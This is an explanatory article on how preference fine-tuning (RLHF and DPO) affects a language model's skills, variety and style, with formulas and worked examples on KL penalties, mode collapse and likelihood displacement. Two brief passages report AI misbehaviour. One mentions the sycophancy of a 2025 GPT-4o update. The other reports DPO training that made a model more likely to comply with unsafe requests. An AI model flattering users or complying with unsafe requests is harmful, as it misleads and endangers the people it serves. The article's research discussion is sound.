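# How preference fine-tuning changes a language model's capabilities and style

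## What preference fine-tuning is and what it can change

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in training large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. A model first learns from a very large amount of text. Its developers then collect judgements about which of two or more answers to a request is better, and adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI credited when it released ChatGPT in 2022.

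Tuned models are far easier to use than untuned ones, but researchers have asked from early on whether tuning makes a model worse at things it could already do, and whether it makes answers longer, more alike or more predictable. Changes in skill and style need separate evidence, because an answer's style can change a great deal without the answer becoming any less correct.

### From base model to tuned model

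In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) notes that a base model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy. He also gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model correctly names George W. Bush, but then continues with state governors, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI trained with RLHF and other methods, also correctly names Bush, then gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

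The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the base model to imitate example answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, but it usually counts only the tokens in the answer, not those in the question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe this stage for OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on the contractors' example answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Most later work followed the InstructGPT recipe.

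RLHF proper then has two steps. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, over 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model is a network that gives an answer a single score r, and the fitting makes score differences match people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a response that scores 2 points higher has about an 88 per cent chance. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these chances unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt. The contractors' preferences are also a noisy target, since they agreed with one another on only about 73 per cent of comparisons.

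The second step needs prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) but no human labels. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The reward model and the SFT model stay fixed throughout (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the separate reward model in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO, trains directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It measures both changes in probability against a frozen model, so like RLHF it depends on a fixed starting point. When the SFT model that produced the pairs is not available, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute to imitate the preferred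 answers, which amounts to an extra round of SFT.

Current recipes are longer. Tülu 3 went through SFT on about a million examples, preference tuning on about a million pairs, and then reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Leading models in 2026 go through many rounds, according to Lambert, and several developers train specialist models and combine them at the end. Comparing a released assistant with its base model therefore measures the combined effect of all these stages, and attributing the difference to preference tuning requires further evidence.

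### Which starting point?

The frozen model in RLHF and DPO is called the reference model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes it as typically a snapshot taken after SFT and before any reinforcement learning. Writers often say "drift from the base model" when they mean drift from this snapshot. Rafailov and colleagues use the phrase "base reference policy" and explain in the same sentence that it is the initial SFT model.

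The difference matters because SFT has already changed the model. If SFT narrowed the range of answers, a penalty for moving away from the SFT model won't widen it again. A run with almost no measured drift from the SFT model can still end far from the base model.

The frozen reference model also varies in practice, and may be the pretrained base model itself, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes. Ouyang and colleagues tried GPT-3 as the reference while looking for ways to undo losses on benchmarks, and got results similar to those with the SFT model. This suggests the choice may not matter much, though the evidence is a one-line remark about one model family. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the researchers replace the reference at intervals during training. After a few replacements,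 the trained model can be close to the current reference but far from the original one. According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), the field has mostly overlooked which model should serve as the reference.

### Ability, default behaviour and format

Suppose an exam asks for the capital of France and requires each reply to end with a line that begins "Answer:". One model writes only "Answer: Paris". Another writes two sentences about the Seine and the French ministries, and then "Answer: Paris". A third writes "The capital of France is Paris." A person would accept all three replies, but a program that searches for the required line would reject the third. The second reply differs from the first in style and the third breaks the required format, but neither suggests that the model has lost the fact.

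If a model wrongly wrote "Answer: Lyon", it might be unable to produce the right answer, or it might produce it under a better prompt, such as one that begins with a few solved examples (a few-shot prompt). Ability here means what a model can do when someone prompts it well, while default behaviour is what it does when someone simply asks.

The gap between the two was wide in GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could answer questions about code and follow instructions in other languages, but only with careful prompting. When asked what a list in a short program was for, it answered the question in about half of its attempts, and in the sample they print it produced a set of multiple-choice options instead. Their labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT, after SFT and RLHF, to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 per cent of comparisons. The figure fell to 71 per cent when a few-shot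 prefix was added to GPT-3's prompt. Part of InstructGPT's lead therefore came from default behaviour that GPT-3 could also produce with some extra text in its prompt. It is hard to say how large that part is, because the prefix came from a contest in which two of the researchers spent an hour each, and because labellers' preferences mix correctness with style.

A longer prompt can do more than a short prefix. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested a prompt of fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, placed before the user's request. With this prompt, models with no assistant training behaved much like assistants. The conversations slightly lowered accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but details of the question's layout changed it much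 more. An experimenter who changed the layout and the model at once could easily mistake one effect for the other.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' manual, treats a skill as suppressed by tuning rather than erased if few-shot prompting (putting a few examples in the prompt) restores it. Recovery is good evidence that the model still has the ability, but failure to recover may just mean that nobody has found the right prompt.

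*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) also gives a formal argument for suppression. It derives, under stated assumptions, that a model tuned to stay close to its reference model changes how it accesses its knowledge but roughly keeps what it has stored. One of the assumptions is that stored knowledge depends on the model's weights only through the probabilities of its answers to the question. This is a strong assumption here, because it ties knowledge to the model's answers to the question as worded, and those need to be distinguished from what the model can do with better prompting.

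Researchers also disagree about how much preference tuning can add. The LIMA paper, an early study of tuning on small datasets, proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which formats to use with users. Lambert disagrees, citing base models that learn long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning on mathematics and then score higher on a wide range of tests. But those gains come from training on checkable answers. He writes that preference tuning itself is largely about style, with a smaller gain in capability, so his view of it is not far from LIMA's.

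### Entropy and KL divergence

A model's default behaviour depends on the probabilities of its possible answers, and two quantities describe how preference fine-tuning changes them. For example, the base model might give each of two answers to a question with probability 0.5, while the tuned model gives the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1.

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

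H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The even split has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. The tuned model's entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so its answer is easier to predict. This drop is an improvement if the second answer is a common misconception. Rafailov and colleagues mention one that half of all people hold, which a model should have some record of but should not assert in half of its answers. If the two answers are instead openings for a short story, the drop means less variety.

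The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The sum from the tuned model to the base model is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The sum in the other direction is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. The results differ because each sum weights the answers by their probabilities under the model it starts from.

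RLHF penalizes the divergence from the tuned model to the reference model, which puts a finite penalty on dropping an answer. If the reference gives two answers equally often and the tuned model stops giving the second, this divergence is only ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the divergence from the reference to the tuned model is infinite. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* calls the direction RLHF uses mode-seeking, because it favours concentration where the reference is already confident, and calls the opposite direction support-covering.

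Tuning can move a model far from its base without changing how varied its answers are. If a base model gave two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and tuning swapped them, the entropy would stay at 0.47 bits, but the KL divergence between the two models would be about 1.76 nats. Neither quantity depends on which answer is true.

Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, and the divergence of a whole answer is the sum of contributions from each token, so longer answers can accumulate more divergence. The divergence also depends on the prompts. Two studies that report "KL from the reference" can be compared only if they measured KL in the same direction, on similar prompts, and in the same unit (per token or per answer).

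### Alignment tax and forgetting

The drawbacks of tuning are usually called the "alignment tax". Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. In *aligning adds time*, Yudkowsky had earlier proposed for debate that a careful project would take at least 50 per cent longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer if that is less. In the wide sense, the tax is anything spent or lost in making a system aligned. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, includes developers' time, extra computing and decreased performance. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, separates lost performance, development cost and delay before release. Leike also proposes measuring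 lost performance by the extra computing needed to make up for it: if a tuned model needs two attempts to match what the untuned one did in one, the tax is 100 per cent. In the narrow sense, the tax is lost capability alone. Askell and colleagues tested for this in 2021, and Ouyang and colleagues used the term for the lower scores they saw on some public benchmarks after RLHF. If scores rise, the tax is negative.

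Forgetting is a drop in performance, after further training, on tasks that the training did not target. It overlaps with the narrow sense of the alignment tax, and the boundary between them varies across papers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses "catastrophic forgetting" only for skills that the model has lost completely and "alignment tax" for skills that prompting can restore. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) applies "catastrophic forgetting" to any drop in average benchmark score from the reference model to the tuned one. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the drop in performance from the pretrained model.

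The choice of baseline can reverse a result. If a base model scores 60 on a set of tests, an SFT model scores 54 and a preference-tuned model scores 56, the preference-tuned model is 4 points below the base model but 2 points above the SFT model. Only the comparison with the SFT model isolates the effect of the preference stage. Averaging can also hide changes. If a model fell ten points on translation and rose ten on arithmetic, its average on the two would stay the same and show no forgetting.

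## What the training objectives predict

RLHF and DPO are both optimization problems, so we can derive what a perfectly trained model would do before training one. For RLHF, the result is a short formula that explains why tuned models become more predictable, but only in part, because it leaves the relative probabilities of answers with equal reward unchanged. DPO has the same optimum in theory, but its loss can fall in ways that RLHF's designers never intended.

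### The optimum of RLHF

Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x, and let π_ref be the reference model, usually the SFT model. For each prompt, RLHF looks for the π that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the answers the model writes. The second is the penalty for drift, and β is its price: each nat of divergence has to earn at least β in extra reward. The solution is

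π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) contains a short proof. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives r = β ln π* − β ln π_ref + β ln Z. If we put this expression for r into J, the reference terms cancel and leave

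J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. So J is highest only when π = π*. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) lists the conditions: a finite set of possible answers, a bounded reward, and a reference model that gives every answer nonzero probability. The result also assumes that the network can represent π* and that training finds it.

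Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z and gives the most useful form of the result:

ln [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = ln [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and the first scores one point higher. With β = 10 the first gets a probability of about 0.52, with β = 1 about 0.73, and with β = 0.1 more than 0.9999. A very large β leaves the reference model almost unchanged, and a β near zero puts almost all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. Only the ratio of reward to β matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the same β can mean a strong penalty with one reward model and a weak one with another.

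If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the answers keep their original ratio, whatever β is. For example, a reference model asked for a joke might tell joke A with probability 0.06 and joke B with probability 0.04, and spend the other 0.90 on poor answers that score one point lower than either joke. With β = 0.1, the optimal model tells A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the probability of a poor answer is close to zero. The output is much more predictable, but A is still one and a half times as likely as B. If a tuned model favors one joke more strongly than that, the cause must be something other than the penalty and a reward that scores both jokes equally.

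### Raters who like familiar text

Human judgement is one possible source. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that when two answers are equally good, raters tend to prefer the more familiar one. They cite psychological findings that people like things they have met before and take easily read text to be truer and better. They model the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

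Here r_true is the real usefulness of the answer, α measures how much raters prefer typical text, and ε is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels. The measure of typicality is the log-probability of an answer under a base model, since pretraining fits the model to a huge amount of ordinary text.

Putting this reward into the optimum produces an extra factor exp(α ln π_ref/β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The optimum becomes

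π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes the power γ greater than 1, which widens the lead of whichever response was already more probable. For the two jokes, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, setting α = 0.4 and β = 0.1 gives γ = 5. Raising the probabilities to the fifth power gives about 0.078 and 0.010, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.88 and 0.12. Entropy falls from 0.97 bits to 0.52, although the two jokes are equally good.

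To test whether raters prefer more typical text, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 42 to 47 per cent higher odds of being rated more helpful. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This test is weaker because the pairs were not matched on correctness and GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the datasets.

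This is good evidence that preferred answers tend to be typical, but it is less clear that they are preferred because they are typical. Two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may give higher probability to clear writing.

Another problem is that the formula for γ uses the log-probability of a whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average per token. For answers of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average amounts to about 0.003 on the whole answer, and with β = 0.1 the power is about 1.03. This can still matter because the log-probabilities of long answers often differ by many nats. A lead of 20 nats would grow by 0.57 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. But the power is far below five, so the joke example illustrates the mechanism without estimating its strength. The derivation also treats the base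 model as the reference model. If the reference is an SFT model, typicality multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by a power of the base model's, and the two models may favour different answers.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model that estimates people's preferences perfectly will also reproduce their preference for conventional answers. Collecting more ratings would therefore not remove the effect.

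### Is RLHF designed to collapse?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) attributes the lack of variety to the objective itself. It concludes that, with common settings, the optimal policy π* often doesn't give every high-reward answer a high probability, even with unlimited computing, good data and perfect optimization.

Their argument follows from the ratio formula. Rewards enter it through an exponential, so when β is small, a small gap in reward produces an enormous ratio between two answers' probabilities. With β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely before fine-tuning. A reward model's scores are estimates, so a gap of 0.1 may be only error, but at the optimum it still almost rules out the lower-scoring answer.

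They also count a second case as collapse. If two answers have equal rewards but the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, their ratio stays at 99 to 1 for every value of the penalty β. This is a correct reading of the formula, but "collapse" is a strong word for it, because training has only preserved the reference model's narrowness. The first case is more relevant to what preference tuning removed.

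When two answers differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which is more likely after training. GX-Chen and colleagues ran a small simulation with two high-reward regions. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two should be equally likely when β = (1.0 − 0.75)/(5.95 − 4.05), or about 0.13. In the simulation, the more likely region switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

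Reversing the KL penalty to KL(π_ref ‖ π), a direction with a reputation for broad coverage, does not make a rare answer more common relative to an equally good common one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that each answer's probability at the new optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant larger than any reward. Answers with equal rewards therefore keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning on checkable answers, instead presents the choice of divergence as a neglected way to prevent the loss of diversity. The two positions are partly compatible, because reversing the penalty can still keep an answer from disappearing.

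*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that π* gives a nonzero probability to every answer that the reference model could give. This doesn't rule out collapse in practice, because that probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴³, and a user who samples a thousand answers will almost certainly never see an answer that unlikely.

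GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model writing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which was more probable before training. This is more narrowing than the optimum predicts, since the two numbers should have kept their original ratio. The optimum also can't explain why some runs settled on 2. Something in the training process, such as chance differences in which answers the model sampled early on, must have added to the narrowing.

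*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward, the first term of J, pushes training towards a few outcomes. On this account, the KL penalty only counters that push, so developers have to tune β carefully to keep variety. This fits the formula for π*, where a stronger penalty always moves π* back towards the reference.

The test with two numbers used a checkable reward, which is not preference tuning. GX-Chen and colleagues came closer to preference tuning in their other language experiment, where they trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model and then tested it on creative questions. Under two standard algorithms, a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.193, while a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.41 to about 0.50. The number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed. In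 the formula, a small β can produce near-total collapse, but a real run with a reward model may lose much less variety.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) made a related argument a year earlier in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, but with a different standard for a good model. They hold that a model's answers should match the spread of people's preferences. If 70 per cent of people prefer an answer that recommends apples and 30 per cent prefer one that recommends oranges, the model should recommend apples 70 per cent of the time and oranges 30 per cent of the time.

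If the Bradley–Terry model, the formula σ(r(A) − r(B)) used to fit reward models, describes people's choices exactly, and the reward model has learned the true rewards, then matching preferences means giving each answer a probability proportional to exp(r). But RLHF gives it a probability proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). The two agree only if β = 1 and the reference model gives all the candidate answers equal probability. Otherwise the trained model's probabilities will not match people's preferences, even though its reward model is perfect.

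Both departures can exaggerate a majority. Suppose the reference model recommends apples 80 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the optimum multiplies its odds of 4 to 1 by the raters' odds of 7 to 3, which gives about 90 per cent apples. Lowering β exaggerates the raters' preference. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other, and the reference model is neutral, the optimum gives the majority answer 60 per cent of the time with β = 0.1 and 98 per cent with β = 0.01. With no penalty it gives that answer 100 per cent of the time, which is the case Xiao and colleagues use to introduce the problem.

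Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme outcome, in which a minority's preferred answer practically disappears. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-tuning methods, attributes this collapse to training without a KL penalty. But Xiao and colleagues' main claim is that the bias remains even with the penalty, and in certain cases can grow towards a 100-to-0 split. They also show that replacing KL with another divergence from the same broad family doesn't remove the bias. They propose replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, because maximizing E_π[r] + H(π), with entropy in nats, gives exactly π ∝ exp(r).

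How serious this is depends on the question. On matters of taste or opinion, a model that turns a 51 to 49 split into near-unanimity misrepresents people's views. But "bias" in this argument means a departure from giving each answer in proportion to how many people prefer it, and few users would want a model to follow those proportions on a factual question that many people get wrong.

### Rising margins and falling probabilities in DPO

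DPO starts from the same optimum and runs it backwards. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The term with Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference between two rewards, and a difference is all that the Bradley–Terry model needs. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore train on pairs without fitting a reward model or computing Z. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

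L = −ln σ(m), with m = β ln [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

The margin m compares how far each answer's log-probability has moved since training began. (These log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the implied reward also depends on an answer's length.) The gradient is

∇L = −β σ(−m) [∇ ln π(y_w|x) − ∇ ln π(y_l|x)]

A training step moves against this gradient, pushing the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down with equal weight. The push weakens as the margin m grows. The factor σ(−m) falls from 0.5 at the start, when m is 0, to below 0.05 when m reaches 3.

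The loss depends only on the difference between the two movements, and very different models can share the same loss. With β = 0.1, all three outcomes below reduce the loss from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.47:

| Change in ln π(chosen) | Change in ln π(rejected) | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0 | −5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| −5 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

In the last row, the model has become about 150 times less likely to write the answer people preferred, but the measured margin looks as good as it does in the first row.

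Having only one label per pair makes this worse, because a larger margin then always gives a lower loss. If many people had compared the same two answers and 70 per cent had chosen the first, the loss would be lowest at a margin of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and a larger margin would raise it. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution and doesn't restrain the model during training, which they see as one reason DPO overfits more easily than RLHF.

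DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answer even though its gradient pushes that probability up. This is called likelihood displacement. It can happen because the same weights produce both answers, so making the rejected answer less likely can also make a similar chosen answer less likely. In a model that stored a separate score for each whole answer, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, a small DPO step on one pair would always make the chosen answer more likely, because it would raise that answer's score and lower the rejected one's by the same amount.

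*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), by Noam Razin and co-authors, develops this explanation and attributes displacement to similarity between the chosen and rejected answers. They measure similarity by comparing the model's internal representations of the two answers (the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score). In severe cases, probability moves from the preferred answer to one with the opposite meaning. When they trained a model to refuse unsafe requests, this could make it less likely to refuse. For example, if both answers in a pair are refusals and one is slightly better worded, training against the worse refusal also makes the better one less likely, and compliance becomes more likely. Removing the pairs with high similarity scores prevented the damage, which supports the view that similarity is the cause.

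### Where the freed probability goes

Probabilities have to sum to 1, so if the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, other answers become more likely. Explanations differ on which answers gain probability, and this affects how varied the model's output is.

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao et al., 2025) describes three effects of DPO. The probability of the rejected answer drops drastically, training degrades into suppressing rejected answers instead of promoting chosen ones, and probability disperses to answers outside the training pairs. The paper derives all three from the gradient of the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The gradient for the rejected answer is larger by a factor of π(y_w)/π(y_l), the chosen answer's probability divided by the rejected answer's, which grows without limit as the rejected answer becomes rare.

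Yan and colleagues' calculation is right, but it exaggerates the imbalance. Changing a model's weights changes its log-probabilities, and the formula for ∇L shows that the gradients with respect to the chosen and rejected log-probabilities are equal in size. The gradient with respect to a tiny probability is huge only because even a small absolute change is large relative to that probability. Yan and colleagues also contrast DPO with reward-model training, whose gradients they find balanced. But they calculate those gradients with respect to rewards, and DPO's gradients with respect to its implied rewards are balanced in the same way. The stronger part of their explanation, which Razin's shares, is that chosen and rejected answers often have many tokens in common, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other.

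Their toy experiment shows the pattern. A small network learned to choose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four responses were chosen answers, four were rejected ones, and two never appeared in the data. The probability of the chosen responses rose at first and then declined, while the two unseen responses became more likely. However, the network trained on the same few examples hundreds of times, whereas DPO on a language model usually makes a single pass through the data.

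The toy model has only two unseen responses, so it reveals little about where probability would go among millions of possible texts. The mechanics of next-token prediction suggest that it would go mostly to tokens that are already likely, which would make output less varied. At each position, the model gives every possible token a score, and probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. A gradient step that makes one token less likely lowers its score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gets the largest increase. Yan and colleagues instead write that the probability disperses at random, which would make output more varied.

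Suppose the next token is A with probability 0.70, B with 0.20, C with 0.09 and D with 0.01, and D belongs to the rejected answer. A single gradient step of size 1 against D changes the probabilities to about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. A gains ten percentage points, nearly all of them from B and C, because D had only one to lose. The researchers Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. DPO also raises the probability of the chosen answer, but this doesn't cancel the effect. Once the two answers diverge, the model predicts their next tokens in different contexts, and the rejected answer's tokens are only pushed down.

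Squeezing is strongest when the rejected token was already improbable. If D had started at 0.70, the other tokens would have had small probabilities and would have received small boosts. It follows that rejected answers written by some other model, which the model being trained would rarely write itself, should do more harm than its own rejected answers. Yan and colleagues tested this combination on mathematics problems with Baichuan2-13B, where GPT-4 gave 32.2 per cent of the starting model's solutions full marks:

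| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Full marks, 13B | Full marks, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| the model itself | the model itself | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| elsewhere | the model itself | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| the model itself | elsewhere | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| elsewhere | elsewhere | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The smaller model's results fit the prediction well, since it lost accuracy only in the two runs whose rejected answers came from elsewhere. The 33B model's results don't fit, because none of its runs lost more than a fraction of a point and the run that used none of its own answers ranked second. The outside answers also differed in quality from the model's own, since the rejected ones came from a weaker model and the chosen ones were the dataset's reference solutions. The experiment therefore supports training on a model's own answers more firmly than it supports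 any one account of where training moves probability.

### From narrower output to lost skills

Lambert describes reinforcement learning as preserving more of the model's earlier knowledge than SFT does. His explanation is that reinforcement learning works on answers the model already writes and can shift them towards higher reward while leaving the rest alone, whereas SFT pulls probability towards the examples from wherever it happens to be. He notes that one might naively expect SFT to forget less, based on the training objectives. SFT minimizes the KL divergence from the example answers to the model, which heavily penalizes a model for missing anything in the examples. RLHF amounts to minimizing the divergence in the other direction, from the model to π*, and a limited model can do fairly well on that measure by concentrating on one good region.

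Another problem with the naive argument is that SFT only trains a model to cover the fine-tuning examples. If those examples include no translation, the model can cover them perfectly and still lose its ability to translate. Broad coverage of the examples also doesn't determine how varied the model's outputs will be. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that SFT models can be less or more varied than the data they imitate, depending on the model and the dataset.

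The RLHF optimum has a similar gap, because the training objective places no condition on prompts outside the training set. It averages over the training prompts, and the formula for π* applies to each prompt separately. If a model stored a separate table of probabilities for every prompt, tuning it on chat requests would leave its translations unchanged. Real models forget because they use the same weights for every prompt. How training on one prompt affects another depends on the network and the data, neither of which appears in J. Developers also stop training well before the optimum, so two runs with the same π* can produce different models.

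Narrowing can improve or damage accuracy, even on the prompts used in training. If the fifth power from the joke example applies to two exam questions, and raters can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones, tuning raises the probability of a right answer from 0.6 in the reference model to 0.88 on one question and cuts it from 0.4 to 0.12 on the other.

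## Small qualitative checks

People can't tell from theory alone what tuning will do to a particular model, so they usually begin by reading its answers. They write a fixed list of prompts, collect answers from the model before and after tuning, and compare them side by side. This check takes little effort and can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, such as a story that stops in the middle.

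*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) calls the wider habit of judging models by personal trial "vibe-testing". Users try tasks from their own work, probe a model's style, give it ambiguous requests, repeat a prompt to check whether the answers are stable, and keep favourite prompts to try on every new model. OpenAI also drew on testers' impressions before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) found OpenAI's later account of its testing much more thorough than its first explanation.

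### A check with eight questions

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, ran such a check on two tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small model that Jo calls "base" although Meta had already tuned it as an assistant. Jo used supervised fine-tuning, rather than training on preferences between answers, to make the model's probabilities match the spread of people's answers. For example, if 54 per cent of people call education spending a top priority, the model should give that option a probability of 0.54. Jo trained one version on OpinionQA, a set of about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from surveys of American opinion, and the other on data from the game show *Family Feud*, where a panel of 100 people gives short answers to questions such as what people read besides books.

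Jo then gave the models eight plain prompts, including a greeting, requests for a short story and a joke, and questions about a favourite colour, the capital of France and the death penalty. Each model answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 1. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At 1, the model samples from its unchanged probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token.

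Jo read the OpinionQA version's answers and saw no discernible difference. But the model's accuracy on MMLU, an exam of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, fell in almost all of the 15 subjects that the paper shows. Jo suggests that training on answer letters disrupted the model's use of answer letters elsewhere. If so, the model may have lost some skill with the exam's format but none of its knowledge.

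The *Family Feud* version did the opposite. Its answers became shorter, about one in three of its stories broke off early, and its jokes consistently stopped after the set-up. One joke, for example, ended with the question of why the scarecrow won an award. But its MMLU accuracy rose in every subject shown, so someone who read only the answers would have misjudged which model had lost accuracy.

Jo concludes that this version's creative abilities became much worse. A simpler explanation is that training on very short answers taught it to stop early, so its jokes end before the punchline. Asking for the punchline in a second message would help to distinguish these explanations. The tuned model told more kinds of joke than the original but repeated stories about a girl in a village more often, so the evidence on variety is mixed. When greeted, the original model replied that it was doing well,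 and the tuned one that it was "functioning properly". Jo counts the tuned model's reply as deflecting the question, but another reader might think it a more accurate reply from a machine.

### What twenty prompts can detect

If tuning gives a model a new fault that affects 10 per cent of its answers, a person who reads one answer to each of 20 prompts has about a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of missing it.

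Finding no faults in 20 answers is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of 20 good answers in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which drops below 5 per cent only when p reaches about 14 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the result is compatible with any fault rate up to about 14 per cent.

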